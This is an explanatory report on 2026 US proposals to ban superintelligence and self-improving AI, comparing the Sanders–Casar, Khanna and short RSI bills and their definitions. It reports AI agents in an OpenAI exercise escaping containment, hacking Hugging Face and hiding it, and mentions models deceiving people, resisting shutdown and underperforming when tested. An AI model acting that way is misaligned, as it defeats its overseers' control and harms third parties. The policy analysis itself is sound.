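# The proposed US ban on superintelligence and self-improving AI

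## What was proposed, and when

In the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed to outlaw artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains, and to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Sanders–Casar bill) on September 23. Representative Ro Khanna of California was planning to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act (the Khanna bill), and a summary of it became public on September 28. In November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Casar called for a much shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement (the short RSI bill). None of these proposals has become law. The Sanders–Casar bill is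 a full legal text, but Casar has so far only suggested the short RSI bill on social media and on a podcast.

### The ideas behind the bills

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Suppose a company uses a model that can write code and run experiments to develop the next model, and it finds a way to train that successor at half the cost. The successor is better at research, so it finds the next improvement sooner, and the model after that sooner still. At the start, people choose the experiments and check the results. The worry is that the steps will later come too fast, or the work will become too difficult, for anyone to follow, and a flaw in one model's goals could pass to the next without a person noticing. People disagree about how quickly such a loop would run and whether a shortage of chips or of time for experiments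 would slow it.

The "self" in the phrase can mislead, because in the example one generation of models builds the next rather than rewriting itself while it runs. The proposals in Congress cover both cases.

Parts of the loop already exist. In December 2026 the Associated Press described the leading models as writing their own internal code, in a story Broadband Breakfast ran as *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had warned by June that AI would soon be able to advance itself without people, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The bills are mainly about these developers, not ordinary users of AI or most firms that build products on top of it.

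Superintelligence is a looser term. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) defines it as theoretical AI that surpasses "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could equal human reasoning. When Sanders announced his bill, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate on its own and beyond human control. The bill's legal definition is broader than either description. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. So when he talks of winning the race for superintelligence, he does not necessarily mean what Sanders and Casar want to ban.

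Self-improvement is one way AI might become superintelligent, and a law could ban either self-improvement or superintelligence itself. To ban superintelligence, Congress has to define how to recognise it before it exists, or at least before it is too late for a ban to matter. Frontier developers already use AI to write much of their code, so to ban self-improvement, Congress has to specify which uses of AI in AI research count. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses both problems, while Khanna's summary and Casar's short bill are mostly about self-improvement.

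### What set the bills off

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents in an OpenAI safety exercise left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the task OpenAI had given them. The agents tried to hide their actions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Sanders and Casar made this incident central to their case. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they added that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had recently acknowledged AI systems escaping control and hacking into other companies. They also said that AI had been used to create new viruses, and took this as a sign that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

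The July incident showed that a leading developer could lose control of systems it already had, during an exercise meant to make them safer, and not know for days. This is strong evidence for one part of the argument for a ban but offers little support for another, because the incident involved neither superintelligence nor a model building its successor. It will alarm people who think much more capable systems would be harder to control, but those who think the remedy is better security around existing systems can accept the same facts and still see no need for a ban.

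The sponsors also presented the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. According to Sanders and Casar, none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments.

### September: one bill and one summary

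Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, at first releasing only a press release and a short outline, not the full text. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI systems until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. In the outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban already covered systems that match or outdo people at thinking, as well as those able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

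OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted the coincidence and called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders had already introduced a bill in June for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and had hosted an expert briefing on AI for his colleagues in mid-September.

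The full bill followed on September 23, the week of Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. According to the Associated Press, which saw the bill first, the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued its rules (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, as Stan (2026) noted in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

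Casar stressed that day that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. He also stressed that, besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", one of six listed traits that the sponsors regard as steps towards superintelligence. Roll Call reported that the traits include the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity of a system to modify its own functions. Another is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, which brings recursive self-improvement under the ban. Casar later asked for a separate bill on self-improvement, although the text of his first bill already covered it.

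Khanna's proposal became public on September 28, when CNBC reported on a summary he had given it. Stan (2026) relayed the contents the next day in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, without having seen the bill. The proposal would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that autonomously change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) called it a temporary ban, which is fair, but the summary sets no end date, and the ban would stay in force if the agency never gave its approval.

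Of the two September proposals, the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence regardless of safeguards, while Khanna's leaves open the possibility that a regulator might one day allow self-improvement. Both would create a federal agency to oversee the most capable models, and both include criminal penalties. Khanna said he based his bill on conversations with AI safety nonprofits rather than on the wishes of AI executives. The nonprofits he named included Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what AI models can do, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

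### November: the election and the call to "Ban RSI"

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on November 3 and take over in January 2027. Reuters then surveyed the party's plans for AI in a story that AsiaOne carried as *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The plans included protecting households from the electricity costs of data centres, requiring independent tests of advanced models, and settling when AI companies are liable for harm. They did not include a ban on superintelligence or self-improving AI. The story mentioned Casar only for his demand that AI executives testify under oath.

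On November 5, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in the research itself. The next day, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released by the podcast *Machine Gods* on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. He described it as a restriction that would last until the situation was under better control. Del Schlangen recounts the episode in a Reason opinion piece hostile to the Sanders–Casar bill, and writes that when Casar was asked how a ban on RSI would work, he pointed back to the bill he had introduced in September.

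That answer leaves the short bill rather undefined. Casar might want to keep only the research-automation trait from the longer bill, without the pause, the new department and the rest. Or he might want a narrower test that applies only when people are no longer involved. These would be quite different laws, because the trait as written depends on what a system can do, whether or not people are supervising it.

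The New York Times reported in November that the proposals in Congress included bans on AI improving itself without human involvement. Khanna's summary and Casar's short bill match that description most closely. The Sanders–Casar bill fits it loosely because its wording goes further.

Other Democrats supported the aims of the original bill. On November 11, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona had called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day one". Sanders himself declared a national emergency over AI and repeated both demands, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

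### Where each proposal stands

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Date | What it would ban | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders and Casar | Announced September 3, introduced September 23 | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor characteristic; it would also pause advanced AI development | Superintelligence permanently; the pause until a new department has issued safety rules | Introduced in both chambers |
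| Khanna bill | Khanna | Summary public on September 28 | Recursive self-improvement, and any model that alters its own basic goals, its containment or the means of shutting it down | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | Summary only |
| Short RSI bill | Casar | Post on November 6, interview released November 11 | Recursive self-improvement | Until there is better control, with no test yet for what that means | Idea |

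The first bill goes by several names. Wilkins calls it the "Ban Superintelligence Act" and describes it as a draft, although Sanders and Casar had introduced it seven weeks earlier. The sponsors' own announcement uses "Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act" in one place.

The Sanders–Casar bill has been introduced, but any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most never come to a vote. It also has little time left, because it will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it under new numbers, and could change any part of it first. Khanna and Casar could wait for the new Congress without losing anything, because neither the Khanna bill nor the short RSI bill has been introduced.

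## How the bill defines superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. Under both versions, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests, however safely it has behaved so far. The first test covers a system that rivals or outdoes people at thinking across many kinds of task. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the introduced text adds the destruction of humanity. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That description is accurate, but it is hard to see how else a law could deal with a harm that might leave nobody to enforce it.

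In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the technology blogger Ganglani (2026) emphasizes the "or" between the limbs of the definition. He thinks a narrow model that can design a pathogen would arguably count as superintelligence, which would please people worried about safety and alarm company lawyers. This example fits his paraphrase of the catastrophe limb, "capable of causing human extinction". It fits less well with the wording in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), which requires the system to be able to "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A program that designs a pathogen but leaves people to make and release it does not execute the plan. The bill would probably cover such a program anyway through its precursor characteristics, which include help with designing biological weapons.

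### What changed in three weeks

In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or ...". They also included any system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced bill raises the threshold, requiring a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

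Other reporters shortened this definition, omitting the word "most", which is important to its meaning. Roll Call wrote "exceeds human cognition across domains", and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) used "AI that exceeds human capabilities". Taken literally, the second phrase would include a pocket calculator.

Suppose officials tested a system on 100 kinds of mental work and found that it beat people at 40, tied with them at 15 and did worse at 45. Under the September 3 wording it is superintelligence, because it matches or exceeds people at 55 kinds of work, which is surely a broad range. Under the introduced wording, ties no longer count, and the performance limb covers a system only if it exceeds people at most kinds of work. This one does so at only 40, so it is not covered by that limb. "Most" also has a fairly definite meaning, more than half, once somebody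 has settled what to count, while "a broad range" could mean 30 kinds of work out of 100, or 70.

Dropping "match" also brings the bill closer to how people in the field use the term "superintelligence". They usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only matches human ability. The definition in the September 3 summary would have banned both as superintelligence.

The words about easy modification were meant to stop a company from keeping a model just below the threshold and upgrading it whenever it liked. A developer can often make a finished model much more capable by training it a little further, connecting it to software tools or giving it longer to work on a problem. But the clause would have been hard to obey, since a company would have to foresee what anyone might later do to its model. Neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions the clause in describing the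 introduced bill. If the sponsors dropped it, the separate ban on precursor characteristics partly serves the same purpose.

Sanders and Casar also seem to have narrowed the part of the definition about catastrophe. In the summary, disempowering humanity included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", but the reported wording of the introduced bill refers only to humanity. "Undermining" is loose enough that it might have covered a system that could run a very large disinformation campaign or break into federal computers, even if humanity as a whole stayed in charge of its affairs.

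That wording also leaves out some of what worries Sanders. He told reporters on September 23 that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call. Neither would destroy or disempower humanity. To stop a system that could cause only disasters on that scale, the government would have to rely on the performance part of the definition, the precursor characteristics or the safety rules that the new department would write.

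### Which of today's models the definition covers

The change of wording matters most for models that companies already sell. If OpenAI's Astra qualifies as AGI, as Brockman suggested in the remark Axios reported, the September 3 definition would have outlawed it on the day it went on sale. The introduced definition would not, because it requires a system to exceed people, not just equal them. Brockman had a product to promote and said only "could", so his remark is weak evidence about Astra, but it does show how close the first version came to covering products already on the market.

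Ganglani argued in October that no current model meets the definition or comes close to superhuman performance in general. He cited benchmark scores he collects and observed that the best language models still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. The observation is fair, but it does not settle whether a model meets the definition, because the performance part of the definition does not require a system to be good at everything. A system that fails at many of an intern's tasks could still beat people at most of the tasks on a long list. By late 2026 the strongest models were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less reliable at other tasks and still sometimes present guesses as facts.

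Whether a model exceeds "human" performance depends on which human it is compared with, and the reported wording doesn't specify this. A typical adult cannot debug a large program, translate a contract from Hungarian and explain a proof in number theory. A leading model can attempt all three and will often succeed. The comparison is much less one-sided when the model is measured against a good programmer, a professional translator and a number theorist, each in their own field. The table shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would probably fare under each reading of the performance part of the definition.

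| Compared with | September 3: "match or exceed" across "a broad range" | As introduced: exceeds in most domains or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Covered | Arguably covered |
| An expert in each field | Arguably covered | Probably not covered yet |

So which human the bill compares AI with matters at least as much as the change from "match or exceed" to "exceed". It is also easier to fix, because the sponsors could specify this in a few words when they reintroduce the bill.

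Under the September 3 summary, the new agency would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer might therefore be able to repair and keep a model that fell just short of the definition, but would lose one that met it.

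The catastrophe limb probably covers no existing model in either version. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed abilities that would help a system trying to take power from people, but breaking into one company's computers falls far short of disempowering humanity. Even Schlangen, who argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today, bases that claim on the precursor characteristics, not the catastrophe limb.

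### How anyone would test for it

The government would decide which systems the pause covers by looking at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can count these operations, but nobody can count capability in the same way. Officials applying the performance part of the definition would have to choose which tasks to test and which people to compare the system with. They would also have to decide what counts as "the system", because a model answering questions on its own may do much worse than the same model with a web browser, a week to work and a thousand copies of itself to share the job.

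Tests also favour work that is easy to mark. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, for instance, was for well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal. Much of the thinking people are paid to do is less clearly defined, such as working out what a client really wants or which of five projects is worth doing. If the official list leaned towards tasks with an answer key, a model could outperform people on most of it and still be a poor substitute for them at work. Tests can also understate a model's ability, because a model may perform worse when it recognises that it is being tested.

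Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, raised the problem on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the proposal is "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He did not explain how, but an administration that controlled the department could, for example, pick tasks on which a company it favoured stayed below the threshold and a rival exceeded it. Marcus was responding to the summary, but the change to "most domains" does not resolve his objection, because somebody still has to decide what the domains are.

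The catastrophe part of the definition is harder to test because nobody can run an experiment to see whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. Evaluators can only test for parts of that ability, such as whether the system can break into well-defended computers, copy itself to other machines, avoid being switched off or persuade people to help it. There is no agreed rule for deciding from these results whether the system could cause such a catastrophe. A system might do well on every test but be unable to combine the abilities, or do badly in the laboratory but find an easier method outside it.

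An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), would have Congress fund the measuring first and decide about a ban later. Its sponsors are Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill also uses the term "artificial superintelligence", but defines it by long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills. A system with superhuman cognitive performance that worked only when someone gave it a task might therefore count as superintelligence under Sanders's bill but not under S. 2938.

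S. 2938 would set up a federal programme to test advanced models. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists classified tests, third-party assessments, blind evaluations, and attacks on a model's restrictions at least as strong as those people use in practice. These would address some of the difficulties above, since a developer cannot easily train a model to pass a classified test, for example. The programme would then help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would draw up options for preventing this, including nationalisation. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation within 360 days of enactment, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki.

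With that order of events, superintelligence could arrive before the recommendation, or before Congress acts on it. Sanders and Casar would instead ban superintelligence at once and leave the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work out how to recognise it. They accept the risk that the ban will take effect before the department has done so.

The department would write the rules with scientific and technical advice from an expert board. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. This process is in effect supporters' answer to critics who call the term "superintelligence" too vague to enforce. Casar has also argued, Roll Call reported, that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

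He has a point, because the ban is backed by prison. A developer has to know before training a model whether the result would be a crime, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give fair notice of what it forbids. Congress often sets a broad standard and leaves the measuring to an agency. It requires new drugs to be safe and effective, for example, and the Food and Drug Administration decides what trials a company must run to show it. But a drug company gets an answer before it sells anything. Ganglani calls a law that jails researchers over something nobody can yet define "a statement of fear, not a framework for safety". If the department published a fixed list of tasks and a passing score before the pause ended, that would answer most of this objection to the performance limb. It is much less clear what the department could publish for the catastrophe limb.

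Marcus suggests getting round the definition with language from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Under Aguirre's wording, companies could keep developing narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. They would have to show a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee anything with more intelligence, generality and autonomy combined before building it. Regulators would not have to identify superintelligence, but they would still have to measure how far a system was from the frontier and decide how much assurance is high. Aguirre's rule would also allow superintelligence if a developer could prove it safe, which the Sanders–Casar bill would not.

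### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

Even a precise legal definition would not stop people from misunderstanding the bill's title. On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI by his preferred name, "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in November.

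The order also does not change what the bill would forbid, because the bill has its own definition of "artificial superintelligence". But the shared term does confuse public debate. When a federal agency says it is bringing Super Intelligence to hospitals, and a senator says the same week that he wants to ban superintelligence, a listener could reasonably conclude that the senator wants AI out of hospitals.

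People were misreading the proposal even before the order. The sponsors had proposed to pause only advanced AI, but on September 3 an X user, Andrew Curran, posted that the bill would pause "all AI development in the United States". His post, which Marcus reproduced, drew about 309,000 views, compared with about 111,000 for a post in which Sanders called for a pause on "advanced AI development". Casar's November slogan, "Ban RSI", avoids the word superintelligence, but few voters will know the abbreviation.

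## What a ban on self-improving AI would forbid

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban self-improving AI through its list of six precursor characteristics. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of them, and as Schlangen points out in Reason, "deploy" includes use inside a company. This matters for self-improvement because a developer could run the whole process on its own computers, with each model building the next, and never release any of them. A law that covered only products on sale would not apply.

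The Sanders–Casar bill covers systems based on what they are able to do, whereas Khanna's summary and Casar's remarks in November are about what a system actually does, which is improve itself. The bill would ban a model that could do most of its developer's research but has only ever drafted emails, while the other two proposals probably would not.

### The precursor characteristics

The first characteristic is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Schlangen mentions one more, and Casar's description of the bill, as Roll Call reported it, adds another three. That makes five capacities:

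- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping someone get further with a design than they would have without the system
- deceiving humans
- modifying the system's own functions

The sixth is probably the capacity to resist being shut down. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* pairs it with unauthorized cyberattacks as a danger for the new agency to remove. The list in the introduced bill includes hacking, so it likely includes resisting shutdown too.

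Two of the listed characteristics cover self-improvement. The one about research covers a model that builds its successor, and the one about modifying functions covers a model that rewrites itself. The others concern harm that a system might do to people, whether or not it improves.

Most of these descriptions, at least as Roll Call and Schlangen give them, set no minimum level of ability or danger. A poker program that bluffs has a capacity to deceive humans. An online shop's recommendation software modifies its own functions, in a sense, when it relearns customers' tastes every night, and so does an AI agent that records its mistakes and follows those notes the next day. Congress presumably doesn't want to imprison people for writing such software, but companies have to plan around the wording of a law. The wording would need a minimum threshold to exclude these programs.

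The sponsors have also described the characteristic about modifying functions in two ways. Casar presented it to reporters as a reason to ban a system. According to Stan, however, the bill's section-by-section summary lists it as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds more like monitoring than a ban. A court would go by the text of the bill, so if the text bans such systems, the milder summary would do little to help a developer who had relied on it.

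### Khanna's ban and Casar's "skinny bill"

Besides models that recursively self-improve, Khanna would ban models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own" (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). Core objectives are the goals a developer trains a model to pursue. Containment means the barriers that keep a model where its developer put it, such as a test environment with no internet connection.

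The prohibition on changing controls would apply even to a model that never became more capable. For example, an agent that gave itself internet access to finish a task sooner would violate it. It is less clear whether the prohibition would have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. They escaped their containment, but a defence lawyer could argue that they used an existing hole and changed nothing. If Khanna wants to cover such escapes, his bill should probably prohibit evading controls as well as changing them.

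An agency would have to approve "the activity" before either prohibition could be lifted. If the bill uses the same word as the summary, the agency could presumably approve some kinds of research and not others. It might let a laboratory's model run experiments under supervision but not let the model choose its successor's goals. The summary does not specify who would have to ask for approval. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If the ban applied only to those four companies, Meta or a well-funded start-up could continue such research.

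Casar has said even less about his short RSI bill. He told NPR's *Machine Gods* podcast that until there is better control, "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated". This is milder than his slogan, "Ban RSI", and could mean that he would accept slowing or limiting RSI. He was speaking in an interview, so he may not have meant anything by the word "unabated". But a limit would be easier to reconcile with his hope that some Republicans might vote for the bill.

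On the podcast, Casar pointed to the Sanders–Casar bill for the details. His short bill might therefore copy that bill's characteristic about research, or it might ban only self-improvement without human involvement.

### One project under all three proposals

An example shows how far apart these wordings are. Suppose a frontier developer wants to halve the cost of training its next model, and its current model is good enough to do most of the research if the company lets it. The company could organise the work in four ways:

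- (a) An engineer writes the training code and uses the current model as a coding assistant. The model completes her functions and finds bugs, but she decides what to try and reads the results.
- (b) The model designs experiments, writes the code and runs them. A person reads each proposal and approves it before the experiment starts.
- (c) The model runs thousands of experiments without asking anyone and settles on a design. A person approves only the final training run, which produces the successor.
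- (d) The model designs the successor, starts the training run and sets the successor to work on the generation after that. Nobody approves anything.

The Sanders–Casar bill would treat all four cases alike because the company uses the same model in each. If the model has the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, the company may not have it, even to help an engineer find a bug. If the engineer in (a) had a much weaker assistant that did little more than finish her lines of code, the bill would not cover it.

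The ban on possession could also apply to people with no connection to AI research. If the developer had published the same model for download, a hospital that downloaded it to summarise patients' notes could be breaking the law. A customer who only sends questions to the developer's servers probably does not possess the model, though prosecutors might still argue that a large customer helps to fund it.

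Both Schlangen and Roll Call refer to systems that "display" a characteristic, but it is not obvious when a system displays a capacity. The model in (d) has plainly done so, but the model in (a) has only fixed bugs, and the company could say that nobody has ever seen it automate research. If a court accepted that argument, developers would have a reason not to test what their models can do, which is surely the opposite of what the sponsors want. The sponsors could avoid this by banning systems that have a listed capacity and requiring companies to test for it.

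Khanna's wording clearly covers (d) and excludes (a), but (b) and (c) are harder to classify. In (b), the model is doing research that will lead to a better model, so one could call it part of a self-improving loop. But each step waits for a person, and most people would probably say the company is improving its model with the model's help. In (c), the model has made nearly all the decisions that determine what its successor will be like. That looks much more like recursive self-improvement, though the company would reply that nothing would have happened without the person who approved the training run. The words "on their own" don't settle either case, because in Stan's account they apply only to the prohibition on changing objectives and controls.

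The word "recursively" is also ambiguous. If a model builds one successor, and the company then switches the old model off and has its engineers design the next generation, the process is arguably not recursive. A strict reading would therefore let every company use a model to build one successor. It would also make the ban hard to enforce in time, because regulators could not call the process recursive until the successor had built a model of its own, and the reason for the ban is that later generations may come too fast for anyone to follow.

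| Who does what | Sanders–Casar bill | Khanna bill | Short RSI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Engineer uses the model as a coding assistant | Covered if the model has the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate research | Not covered | Not covered, unless Casar copies the Sanders–Casar wording |
| (b) Model runs experiments, person approves each | As in (a) | Unclear, probably not covered | Unclear, probably not covered unless Casar copies that wording |
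| (c) Person approves only the final training run | As in (a), and the capacity is easier to prove | Unclear, probably covered | Unclear; depends on what counts as human involvement |
| (d) No person involved | Covered | Covered, though perhaps not on the first turn of the loop | Covered |

If Casar copies the characteristic about research into his short bill, the last column becomes the same as the first.

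Frontier developers already work in ways that resemble (a), and increasingly (b), although how much of the research their models do has to be measured. The wording of a ban would therefore decide whether it stops what these companies do every day or only something most of them would say they have not started. CNN made a similar distinction when it covered Anthropic's warning in June, calling AI systems that can advance themselves "full recursive self-improvement" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). The word "full" implies that partial kinds exist, and neither Khanna nor Casar has said whether those would be legal.

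### Whether the bill outlaws today's models

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw today's AI. His first argument is that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

This does the bill little harm, because Congress has to define only the terms that a prohibition depends on, and this one depends on the capacity to automate or accelerate research. It is more awkward for Casar, who offered this bill as his explanation of how a ban on RSI would work.

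Schlangen also objects to the phrase "could lead to". The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any characteristic that could lead to superintelligence, and lists the six. Almost any ability that makes a system more useful could lead to superintelligence, including a long memory or skill at mathematics. If the six are only examples, prosecutors could add a seventh, and developers could not know in advance what the ban covered.

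If the six characteristics are the whole list, the phrase is mostly harmless. It could help a defendant, who might argue that a listed characteristic counts only where it really could lead to superintelligence. That reading would exempt the poker program. Schlangen writes that the ban applies to a system with "even one of those traits", which suggests a closed list, and courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. This part of his objection therefore looks weaker than he makes it sound, but the sponsors could resolve it by stating that the list is complete.

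The word "could" would be harder to remove from the bill. Nobody knows how much automated research would speed up progress, or where it would end. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but concluded that its effects on the pace of AI and its risks are "less understood". If the bill covered only characteristics that *will* lead to superintelligence, prosecutors could not prove a case until superintelligence had arrived.

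Schlangen's best argument relies on a September press release in which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of banned characteristics. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether models have "greatly" accelerated research, even after METR's November estimate, but he says "automate" needs no such qualifier.

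The ban refers to automating the *process* of AI research and development, and a model that does some of the work has not automated the process. If doing some of the work were enough, the ban would cover software that researchers have used for years to try out thousands of settings for a model and keep the best. A court would probably look for something closer to the whole process, which would give a defence to a developer whose engineers still choose the research and check the results. The developer would still have to deal with "greatly accelerate", where its position is weaker. If it has told investors that its models transformed its research, it will struggle to convince a jury that they made only a modest difference.

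The press release would not settle the matter in court either, because judges start with the text of a law and give much less weight to what its sponsors told the press.

Whatever one thinks about automated research, OpenAI's agents could already hack when they broke into Hugging Face. Schlangen is therefore right that, on the wording he describes, the bill would outlaw leading models that exist today. But his headline claim, that the bill would criminalise today's AI for what tomorrow's might do, fits this example badly, because the agents had already done the hacking.

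Sanders and Casar would probably accept the conclusion but deny that it is an objection to the bill. Schlangen links to a passage of the press release in which they describe what current models can do, and it ends with "That is unacceptable." They also built their case for the bill on incidents involving existing systems, which a ban on only future models would leave in place. And if a company's current models can do the research, they would build the dangerous successor, so a ban that left them running would come too late to prevent it.

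The reply is coherent, but the sponsors have not always talked as if they meant it. Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies that are losing control "make these products even more advanced". That is a reason to stop the next model, but it doesn't address withdrawing the present one. Many of the medical breakthroughs that Casar looks forward to may also come from the same general-purpose models. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that researchers in many sciences are trying to speed up their work with AI. A model that can plan experiments and write software for biologists can do much the same for AI researchers.

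A developer might be able to keep its model by removing the banned capability under the new agency's supervision. This could work for some weapons knowledge, which a developer can try to keep out of the training data. It is much less promising for AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics and careful experiments, because a model without those skills would have little commercial value. A developer could instead train the model to refuse such work, but the model would still have the capability, and users have often persuaded models to do what they were trained to refuse.

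*Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a user's petition on Resistbot, a service for writing to Congress, gives another answer to the complaint about vague wording. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries take an expert to interpret. Yampolskiy was discussing the definition of superintelligence, but his argument also applies to the characteristics. Experts could decide how much help with a weapon counts as uplift, or how much acceleration counts as great. They would need to do so before the ban took effect, especially since the criminal penalties, Schlangen reports, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

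### What "without human involvement" could mean

A ban that applied only when no person was involved would avoid most of these difficulties. It would not cover the engineer with her coding assistant or the hospital. But the drafters would have to define involvement, and neither Khanna's summary nor Casar's remarks define it.

In the loosest sense, people are always involved. Even in (d), someone at the company bought the chips, gave the model its goal and left it running. If that were enough, the ban would forbid nothing. In the strictest sense, a person would have to make every decision that affects the successor, and even (b) might be illegal because the model chooses which experiments to propose. Congress presumably means something in between, such as a person who approves the important steps. Ordinary usage would not require that person to understand the steps. Someone who clicks "approve"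 has taken part, so a court would have trouble convicting a company of acting without human involvement if the company had records of those approvals.

This could easily happen without anyone setting out to cheat. Suppose that in (b) the model proposes 2,000 experiments a day and the company assigns one engineer to approve them. If she works for eight hours without a break, she has a little over 14 seconds for each. After a few weeks in which nearly all the experiments turn out to be sensible, she will stop reading them. The company might hire more engineers, but each extra reviewer would cost money and slow the project, and a rival with only one would also be complying with the law.

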